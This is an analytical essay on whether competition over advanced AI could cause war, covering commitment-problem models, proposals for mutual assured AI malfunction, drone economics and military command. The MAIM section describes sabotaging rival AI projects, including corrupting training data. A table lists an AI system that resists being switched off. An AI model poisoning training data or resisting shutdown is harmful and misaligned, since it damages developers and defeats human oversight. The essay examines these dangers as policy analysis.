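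War is hard to explain as a rational choice, because both sides lose lives and property that they could have kept by settling beforehand. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the best-known explanation, which the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Governments may fail to agree because each hides its real strength and has reason to exaggerate it. They may also fail because one of them will have no reason to keep an agreement once it has grown stronger. This second problem, called a commitment problem, can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

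### A bargain that will not last

In a two-period model, two countries divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining country would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with probability *p* − *d*, where *d* is the size of the shift in power. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by *c*, and whoever wins a war now keeps both prizes.

Fighting now is worth 2*p* − *c* to the declining country. Suppose the rising country tries to buy peace by conceding the whole of today's prize. In the second period it will concede only what the declining country could get by fighting then, which is *p* − *d* − *c*. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − *d* − *c*, and the declining country prefers war now when

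2*p* − *c* > 1 + *p* − *d* − *c*, or *d* > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 0.7, the limit on the shift is 0.3 and war now is worth 1.4 − *c*. With a shift of 0.5, peace is worth only 1.2 − *c*, so the country fights. With a shift of 0.2, peace is worth 1.5 − *c*, so the country accepts its decline.

The rising country could prevent the war by making a promise that both sides believed. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and the shift is 0.5. Fighting now gives the declining country 1.3 and the rising country 0.5. If the declining country instead took all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, it would get 1.4 and its rival 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But both know today that by tomorrow the declining country could get only 0.1 through war, so the rising country would have no reason to hand over 0.4.

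Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. They warn that a penalty large enough to bind a government today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and more powerful. The government may also change, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once they can have it. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

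### What happens when the assumptions change

The limit of 0.3 depends on several simplifications. The table shows how large the shift must be to cause a war when one simplification changes and *p* stays at 0.7. Every row except the last assumes that war costs very little.

| Assumption | Shift needed for war |
|---|---|
| Basic model | More than 0.3 |
| The later prize is worth five times today's | More than 0.06 |
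| The shift has only an even chance of happening | More than 0.6 |
| Victory now secures the later prize only half the time | More than 0.65 |
| War costs 0.5 | No shift is large enough |

The case for attack therefore depends heavily on how long the lead would last. A country might fight over a small shift if it expects to live under its rival's power for decades, but it can wait if it expects to catch up soon. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a promise of restraint has to hold only until the strategic situation changes.

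Uncertainty usually makes waiting more attractive. In the basic model with a shift of 0.5, the declining country fights only if it thinks the shift is more than 60 per cent likely. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival thought each was 50 per cent likely, given that the ones before it were true, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent.

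The cost of war drops out of the basic calculation only because the declining country could still gain by fighting later. If war costs 0.5, a later war with a 20 per cent chance of victory is not worth fighting, so the country can expect nothing in the second period. But today's whole prize is still worth 1, more than the 0.9 the country can expect from war now. A nuclear war would cost far more than the prize in either period.

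In the model, the declining country will fight only if its present chance of winning, *p*, is above one half, because it can have all of today's prize without fighting. The temptation is greatest for a country that is still far ahead but expects to lose its lead. If *p* is 0.9, an expected drop of just over 0.1 is enough to make it attack.

That fits the conclusion of Burdette and Demelash (2025) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judged that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a country trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely to start such a war than one trying to prevent a monopoly.

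History gives some support to the low estimate. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but serious people considered both, which suggests that the temptation to attack is real.

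### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

The size of the shift depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe three possible paths in the OpenAI paper on AI and international security. AI may improve gradually as developers spend more on it, or suddenly become much more capable once they pass some threshold. It may also be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary ones elsewhere.

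In one hypothetical case, one nation leads in AI and its rival is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, while the rival can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually, the rival loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the rival may lose more by waiting.

The gradual path is less safe than this suggests. If the future is worth five times as much as the present, a loss of 0.1 in a single period exceeds the limit of 0.06. Slow change helps mainly because it gives the second nation time to copy the leader's methods, buy more chips or build weapons that the leader's AI does not threaten. The assumption that the second nation is permanently behind rules out this remedy.

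Uneven progress may be the hardest kind to judge. If a country led in cyber operations but lagged in drones or shipbuilding, each side might conclude that it was the one in decline. But a lead in one narrow field is easier to overcome than a lead in everything.

Even a steady increase in computing power can have an abrupt effect. Suppose a plan for moving supplies looks attractive for seven steps and ends in disaster at the eighth. An AI planner that can look seven steps ahead will fall into this trap, while one that can look eight steps ahead will avoid it. Pruet and colleagues expect sudden changes in what a military can do whenever its planning passes the depth of a typical trap. But real operations contain traps of many depths, so the jumps might average out into a smoother change.

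They also suggest measuring National Inference Compute (the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality) and the time the country would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. These figures would help a government see a rival's lead coming, but it would learn little from them about how the rival was using its computers.

### A century of military science in ten years

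Pruet and colleagues imagine the largest shift coming from faster research, as in their scenario where research on undersea sensing speeds up tenfold. They warn that no government has the organisation or experience to handle "a century of military science occurring every decade".

When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, experts disagreed sharply about whether AI would speed up science at all. Microsoft's chief executive hoped to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI might slow science down by letting researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues thought the case for acceleration was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of the effect.

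They also treated it as an open question whether AI could make discoveries as unexpected as the gene-editing method CRISPR. During 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which removes much of the doubt about its ability to find new ideas. These results are weaker evidence about weapons, because a computer can check a proof but engineers have to test a new sonar at sea.

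Materials science lies somewhere between the two. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, because superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. That disturbance fades rapidly with distance, which better software can't change, but such sensors would ease the limit. By February no one had confirmed a breakthrough.

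Faster discovery shortens only part of the time it takes to field a weapon. Suppose a new sensor would normally take ten years to invent and ten more to engineer, manufacture and deploy. If AI makes the invention ten times faster and changes nothing else, the whole process takes 11 years instead of 20. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up factories, sea trials and training by the same factor.

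Fearon makes this argument in more detail in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He accepts that AI might produce brilliant ideas about drone swarms, but argues that turning them into weapons would still involve factories and thousands of small decisions, made by people with different goals and different information. Armed forces are also slow to adopt what they buy.

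The tenfold scenario is therefore most plausible for software. A cyber weapon needs no shipyard, and its developers can test much of it on a copy of the target's programs. For submarines and missiles, even a doubling of the overall pace would be remarkable. It would also be dangerous, because a government that expected to have ten years to replace a force could have only five.

Governments may do little while scientists disagree about whether AI will overturn existing defences, because costly preparations look premature. Pruet and colleagues suggest that this inaction may have produced a period of "false stability". If so, a government could discover its weakness late and suddenly, when preventive attack would look most attractive.

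### Five national security problems

The fear of falling behind is one of several dangers that advanced AI might bring. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes five dangers that Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd identified. Fearon responded to their list in his essay.

| Problem | What might happen | Fearon's view |
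|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind | Too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an attack |
| Systemic shifts | Widespread use of AI changes the balance of power | Too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an attack |
| Empowered non-experts | AI guides people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Deserves more attention |
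| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own and resists attempts to switch it off | No considered view |
| Instability | The race itself leads to war | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts would both change *d*, but at different speeds. Mitre notes that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. That makes a slow shift more likely than a sudden one, and gives the second country to reach AGI reason to think it can still compete.

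Fearon's theory explains how a shift in power can cause a war, but he doubts that AI will produce a large enough shift between nuclear powers. His example is North Korea, whose economy is minuscule beside that of the United States or China. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless the country had a strong ally. Now North Korea is quite secure against invasion, and would remain so even if the United States became richer or more inventive. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

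In the two-period model, nuclear weapons make war more damaging and let the declining country keep what it values most even after a large shift in power. This is a persuasive reason not to expect a war over national survival, unless AI lets the leader disarm its rival. The argument is weaker for disputed territory or influence abroad, which states have often fought over and a nuclear threat may not protect.

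A rival's lead also matters only if leaders believe in it. Mitre told the senators that nations' perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends less on how close a country is to AGI than on what decision-makers expect. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He adds that Chinese leaders may not feel desperate. They might let American companies reach AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and count on China to put the technology to better use.

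In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark (2025) discusses the same RAND research and describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. If war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, telling them how powerful it may become could add to the danger. But leaders who learned nothing until a rival announced a breakthrough would have less time to think, and they would probably hear about it from people who wanted to sell them something or wanted a war.

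The essays also differ on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that companies in a race already cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as their systems become more capable. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments that expect a decisive advantage have strong reasons to keep their progress secret. A fast race would then be more likely to shorten the time for decisions than to clear up the ambiguity.

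### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to manage the danger with threats instead of promises. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals because it may lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. They conclude that rivals will disable the project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this has little reason to start one.

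They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. A country might begin by spying on its rival's project, then secretly sabotage it by bribing an employee or corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs badly. Next, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then a missile strike. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

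They say MAIM describes the situation great powers are already in, because AI projects are hard to protect. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and could bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and even harder to expand. Spies could still get inside, and rivals could attack it during construction.

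The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, and improve their cyber weapons so that they would not have to use missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit their defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. The standoff is meant to give governments time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

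This is a clever answer to the commitment problem. Because the leading country's AI remains exposed to attack, the country does not have to convince rivals that it will treat them well later. But this works only while the AI remains exposed. If advanced AI helps its owner find spies and repair software, rivals may lose this protection when they need it most.

### Could rivals see the project, stop it and avoid a war?

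Lonergan doubts that anyone could define the point at which a project becomes dangerous, or find reliable signs that a rival was approaching it. Satellites can help estimate a data centre's size, but Delaney notes that they can't show which algorithms it runs. Judging a rival's progress will get harder as companies keep their best models private for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing anything else.

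The reply about spying is strong for now, and Delaney agrees that a few well-placed spies would give a government decent knowledge of its rival's plans. But a spy can report what a company is attempting and still be wrong about whether it will succeed, because even the developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. The government would have to choose between attacking a project that might have failed anyway and waiting until it was too late.

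Sabotage also has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose one country has a two-year lead and each successful act of sabotage sets it back six months. Its rival needs four successes to close the gap. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of working, the rival will need about seven attempts on average. If each attempt also has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, the rival is slightly more likely than not to be caught at least once in those seven attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium after it.

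If AI companies learned to resist hackers and spies, rivals would have only more violent ways to stop them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and that American companies would lose many of their best foreign researchers by pursuing it. They recommend enough protection to stop terrorists but not the most capable governments. Companies may find it hard to aim for that level, because fixing a security flaw keeps out terrorists and governments alike.

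The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. Secret sabotage works best when the victim never finds out, but that weakens its value as a deterrent, because deterrence works best when everyone knows who will retaliate and why. Training runs also often fail on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for sabotage, but it could also lead a government to blame an ordinary software fault on a rival and respond to an attack that never happened.

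Threats of retaliation may not deter sabotage either. Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter. Even an attacker who expects to be identified might welcome retaliation against its own AI projects, because a country that is behind in the race has less to lose if both sides' data centres stop working. The leader would therefore have to threaten something more valuable, which could escalate a dispute over AI into a war.

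Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a clear ladder of responses would keep the conflict limited, and that the alternative is a race with no restraint. A ladder would probably help with open attacks, which both sides can recognise. It helps less with secret attacks, which the proposal relies on most.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises another objection. It argues that if the first country to reach AGI gains an enormous advantage, the threat of sabotage will not produce a stalemate. Instead, each side will hurry to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. The argument assumes that the advantage would come almost at once, which is doubtful for everything except software because weapons take time to build. But leaders who believed that assumption might still rush to launch.

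MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a stable system. Lonergan concedes that credible threats to the power supplies, chips and data centres behind advanced AI could influence a rival's choices, even if they could not stop AI development. A government planning a secret project to dominate the world should expect others to interfere, but they might interfere at the wrong moment, fail, or keep going after they succeed.

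Some analysts prefer to reduce what the trailing side has to fear. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. In the two-period model, such measures make *d* smaller. A country can also begin them without trusting its rival or attacking it.

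## Managing armed forces equipped with AI

A country's resilience against a rival's AI depends heavily on its ordinary armed forces. Governments have to decide which weapons to buy, who may order their use and how units will learn to work with them. These decisions also affect stability, because a force that is effective only if it strikes first, or that nobody can recall, makes a crisis more dangerous whatever its owner intends.

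### Many cheap weapons or a few good ones

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very capable weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, which costs about $80 million. Critics of this policy often rely on a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

Suppose two forces shoot at each other, and every surviving unit can fire at any enemy. One side has *A* units, each of which destroys *α* enemies a minute, and the other has *B* units, each of which destroys *β*. Their losses are then

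d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*.

It follows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 200 aircraft fight 100 identical ones, they win with about 173 left.

If 950 cheap drones fight 100 better aircraft, each better aircraft has to be about 90 times as effective as a drone to break even:

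(950 / 100)² ≈ 90.

RAND's 2026 report on future warfare uses a closer contest. According to ScienceBlog, 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, fight 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The jets destroy only a little over two drones for each jet lost, because a nine-to-one advantage in lethality produces nine kills per loss only when the two sides have equal numbers.

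RAND took the factor of nine from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Its analysts think this is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. One comparison is weak evidence for such a limit, and a stealthy aircraft might exceed it by shooting down drones that never detect it.

The report's cost argument is stronger. RAND's analysts estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective to offset the larger number of robots the same money could buy. But leaving out the pilot, the ejection seat and the life support accounts for part of that saving, and would make a high-quality autonomous jet cheaper too.

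The drones' victory in RAND's example is also fragile. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| RAND's example | Drones win with 304 left |
| Jamming or long-range missiles remove 50 drones before they can shoot | Draw |
| The drones arrive in three equal waves | Jets win with 238 left |
| Each aircraft can fight only one opponent at a time | Jets win with 194 left |

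The last two rows show how much the outcome depends on concentrating fire. If the drones can't all reach the battle together, they lose most of the benefit of their numbers. Limited ammunition, by contrast, hurts the better aircraft. A hundred of them with eight missiles each can shoot down at most 800 of 950 drones before returning to reload, so no improvement in quality could win that battle in one flight.

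Missiles and attack drones break another of Lanchester's assumptions, because they arrive in salvos instead of a steady stream, and defenders can shoot some of them down. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, recommends a model by the American naval researcher Wayne Hughes for such cases. In its simplest form,

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship.

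In a simple example, two fleets have ten ships each. Each ship can fire four missiles and intercept two, and two hits disable it. The fleet that fires first sends 40 missiles, 20 get through, and all ten enemy ships are disabled before they can fire back. If both fleets fire at the same time, both are disabled.

Hughes advised commanders to "fire effectively first", which is sound tactically but bad for stability. The value of a successful surprise attack, which Schelling calls *h*, is close to 1. But if every ship could intercept four missiles, the first salvo would achieve nothing. A government that buys only attack drones because they are cheap may therefore end up with a force that has to shoot early. Interceptors, decoys and dispersed bases make it safer to wait.

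How armed forces store autonomous aircraft also affects crises. ScienceBlog reports that they could treat the aircraft more like missiles, keeping them in warehouses for years and testing them occasionally. That would save money, but a rival would find it hard to tell how large the force was or how soon it could fight.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports buying cheap weapons in large numbers. In late 2025 Davis reported that Ukraine could afford to make four million drones a year. One Ukrainian company was making more than 30,000 a month, while the entire United States was making 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells. *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (Salinas and LeVay, 2025) cites estimates that drones cause 60 to 70 per cent of casualties.

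Many of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. An army can buy more than 130 of them for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. Davis points out that if only one in ten succeeded, the drones would still achieve 13 times as much for the money. One in ten is an illustrative figure, but the success rate could fall below 1 per cent before the Javelin became the better bargain. The comparison leaves out the pilots' time, and soldiers facing a tank at close range may not have time to keep launching drones until one succeeds.

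Russia has had similar success with the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) counts roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, often against equipment worth millions. In January 2026, a Lancet destroyed a Gepard anti-aircraft gun. Russia's claim that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets is more doubtful, since Russia has reason to exaggerate.

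The fighting lends less support to Lanchester's law itself, which favours concentration, because in Ukraine a concentrated force attracts drones from every direction. Davis concludes that troops have to stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, gather briefly to take an objective, and then scatter again. The law applies only while they are gathered.

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has warned that what worked on land in Ukraine would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A small drone that flies 20 kilometres needs a ship or aircraft to carry it most of the way, so any cost comparison should include that ship or aircraft.

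The main weakness of cheap drones has been their vulnerability to jamming. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most drones there were remotely piloted and useless without their radio link. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier RAND wargame in which remotely operated ground vehicles also had easily exploited weaknesses compared with both crewed and fully autonomous ones, and players often used the robots as bait.

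Engineers have responded to the jamming of drones with fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam, and with software that takes over steering near the target. Ruzic reports that Bumblebee drones, which can steer their own final attack, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Jamming gives armies a reason to let machines decide more, even if their commanders would prefer to keep control.

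### Central control or delegation

AI strengthens the case for both central control and delegation. It could let one headquarters follow thousands of units at once, but it could also give a captain in the field analysis that used to require a large staff. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates delegation with an officer who receives a short AI assessment of a possible artillery position and requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still studying the whole battlefield.

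RAND's analysts expect neither side to win outright. According to ScienceBlog, they think armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. They argue that commanders lack information more than thinking power. A captain may see that a bridge is down, while headquarters knows that another unit will need the road tomorrow. Smarter software can't give either of them a fact that only the other has. Burdette and his colleagues therefore advise the US military to look for uses of AI that draw on mission command, mass and deception.

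This argument is convincing as long as communications are poor. If every unit could send everything its sensors detect to headquarters, the captain would lose much of his or her advantage, and generals would be tempted to direct individual vehicles. An army that trains with good communications in peacetime could therefore learn habits of central control that fail under jamming.

Officers can also have less delegated authority than they appear to. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* observes that AI filters what commanders see. If software from headquarters shows a captain only three of thirty possible targets, much of the captain's authority has passed to the people who decided how the software ranks targets.

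How much to delegate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a force finds 100 targets but can reach headquarters only 60 per cent of the time. If headquarters must approve every strike and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the force makes about 59 correct strikes and one wrong one. If local units decide alone and are wrong 5 per cent of the time, they make 95 correct strikes and five wrong ones. Delegation is the better choice unless a wrong strike does more than about 9.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

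In a war against a non-nuclear enemy, many commanders would accept that trade-off. Near a nuclear power's early-warning sites or command posts, one wrong strike could matter more than all the others combined. A sensible force would therefore delegate some decisions and keep others at headquarters, even within the same operation.

### When the controlling ship is lost

The US Navy first deployed an uncrewed surface vessel alongside an aircraft carrier and its escorts in October 2026. The Navy has not disclosed what the vessel carries, but its acting secretary, Hung Cao, suggested that such vessels could add firepower when he said "Imagine having more guns out there". Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what these vessels should do if an enemy sinks the ship that controls them.

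Designers have to choose a rule in advance.

| When contact is lost, the vessel | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or goes home | It can't start a fight on its own | An enemy can remove it from battle by jamming |
| Continues with its last order | It can finish its mission | It may keep attacking after a ceasefire |
| Takes orders from another ship | A person stays in control | The ships must share codes, which an enemy might steal |
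| Decides for itself | It can respond to new threats | It may attack something its owner would have spared |

Deciding what a vessel should do when it loses contact raises the always/never dilemma again, this time with conventional weapons. A vessel that goes home won't attack without authorization, but it may be missing when commanders need it, while one that fights on carries the opposite risk. Designers can reduce both risks by limiting what the vessel may do on its own and for how long. A vessel might keep shooting down incoming missiles after it loses contact but stop attacking ships, and its permission to attack might expire after an hour unless someone renews it.

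A fleet is less likely to lose control of its uncrewed vessels if several ships can control them. Suppose one ship controls 20 uncrewed vessels and has a 20 per cent chance of being sunk. The fleet then has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of all 20 at once, and the enemy has a strong reason to attack that ship early. If any of four ships could take over, and each faced the same risk independently, the chance of losing all four would be 0.16 per cent.

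*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that the alliance practise with backup communications and give commanders some authority in advance for situations that leave no time to ask permission. The backups carry little risk. Advance authority prevents paralysis, as Kunertova argues, but it also lets a commander act on a false report before anyone senior can object. Such authority is safest for defensive measures that the other side can't mistake for an attack.

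### Learning to use what armies buy

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, has stressed the importance of assimilation, or absorbing a technology into an organisation rather than just acquiring it. An army can own a good weapon for years before it changes the training, supply and tactics that would make the weapon useful.

The Union Army's reluctance to adopt repeating rifles, Horowitz's example of a trust gap, also shows why assimilation is hard. The Spencer rifle held seven rounds, and a soldier could fire perhaps 15 a minute, compared with two or three with a muzzle-loader. By Lanchester's law, firing five times as fast is worth about as much as 2.2 times as many soldiers. Yet James Ripley, who ran the army's Ordnance Department until 1863, resisted large orders.

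Ripley was wrong about the rifle's value, but his worry about ammunition was reasonable. A soldier firing 15 rounds a minute would use up 60 cartridges in four minutes. The Spencer also needed special metal cartridges, which wagons had to bring to the front. To benefit from the rifle, the army had to change its factories, supply trains and soldiers' habits, and the officers responsible for all three had to do this while fighting a war.

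Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors as well as technical ones. RAND's report warns against merely adding AI to existing ways of fighting, and against loading every robot with expensive features, which ScienceBlog calls the urge to "gold-plate". If officers have to fill in a loss report for each cheap drone, they will soon be as reluctant to risk it as they would an expensive one.

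Training has to prepare people to work when the software fails. Kunertova notes that people lose skills as they hand tasks to machines. If 20 people with Maven do targeting work that once took 2,000, the army can't return to the old method during a cyberattack, because the other 1,980 people have gone elsewhere. Regular exercises with the software switched off would at least show commanders how much their units could still do.

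Maintenance becomes harder to judge when most weapons sit in storage. In RAND's example, the drones lose their advantage if all the jets work and just over 5 per cent of the drones fail to take off. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of a large stock works, inspectors would have to test 59 drones chosen at random and find no failures. They would need to repeat the test after any software update that could affect the whole stock.

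### Updates under fire

Frequent software updates matter because enemies adapt. Suppose an opponent needs eight weeks to find a way to jam or fool each new version of a drone's software. If developers then take two weeks to field a fix, the drone works well 80 per cent of the time. If they take six months, it works well about 24 per cent of the time, however good each version is when it first arrives.

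Ruzic thinks this speed explains much of the difference between armies. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while the Lancet's manufacturer responds to operators' complaints within weeks. In Ukraine, software developers work close to the units and update their software during the fighting. German contractors also send updates directly to the front, and Britain's defence readiness minister has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two.

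Ruzic argues that scarcity forced Russia and Ukraine to make choices that richer countries could avoid. That is plausible for cheap drones, but the war also provided constant evidence of what worked, which reform can't do. Ruzic accepts that no peacetime army could copy Ukraine's whole system. An army can still place engineers with its units and pay companies according to results in the field.

Faster updates are also risky, because a faulty one sent to 950 identical drones could ground them all on the same day or make them all misidentify the same kind of ship. Sending it to 50 drones first would add a few days but limit the damage. Testing each change also takes time, so a responsible military will always update more slowly than the software industry can.

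### Depending on commercial developers

Armed forces now rely on companies for language models as well as weapons, and those companies may have views about how their products are used. In early 2026 the Pentagon feuded with Anthropic, which develops Claude. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) explains that the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill.

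CNAS published its account on 4 March, four days after the war with Iran began. The military was reportedly already using Claude in its targeting, so it was fighting with a model whose developer disputed some of the model's possible military uses.

A government answerable to voters has a better claim than an AI company to decide which lawful operations a country carries out. But the company knows more about where its model fails, and its warning that the model is too unreliable to select targets is technical advice as much as a moral objection. The worst outcomes would be for a commander to discover a restriction on the model's use during a crisis, or for a government to remove all restrictions without learning why the company imposed them.

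Besides disputing permitted uses, a developer might retire a model that a military relies on, or change it in ways that help ordinary customers but disrupt military work. A defence ministry can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version that it runs on its own computers, and by keeping a second supplier ready. The fixed version will gradually fall behind the best models, which is probably acceptable for maintenance records but less so for cyber defence.

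Kunertova proposes that NATO adopt a code of conduct for its dealings with AI companies. It would cover the choice of suppliers, gaps in what companies know about military needs, and rules for civilian software engineers in war zones. Rules for engineers are becoming urgent because an engineer who changes a drone's targeting software near the front does work close to a soldier's, and an enemy may treat the engineer as a target.

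### A new American command and a Chinese counterpart

The United States is attempting a large reorganisation of its drone forces. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). By early July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the appointment of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command.

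Vincent (2026) describes the timetable for setting up the command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 30 November gave officials until 4 December to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics, and until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

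A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, although the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Money may be a greater obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in late October that the start-up funds depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

The early attention to careers is a good sign, because people rarely master a technology unless it helps them get promoted. A separate command could also break the habit of treating drones as accessories to crewed ships and aircraft. But it could leave the rest of the force with little reason to learn about drones, and ten months is a short time to assimilate a new technology. The memo's mission covers rapid production, adaptation and "winning the cost exchange". The command will also need rules for drones that lose contact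 with their operators or encounter the forces of a nuclear rival.

Hegseth's team calls the effort Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415, which Hegseth attributed to a new technology, the longbow. Vincent points out that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War. The longbow also wasn't new. English archers had used it at Crécy 69 years earlier, and it took years of practice to shoot well, so Agincourt is a better example of assimilating a technology than of inventing one.

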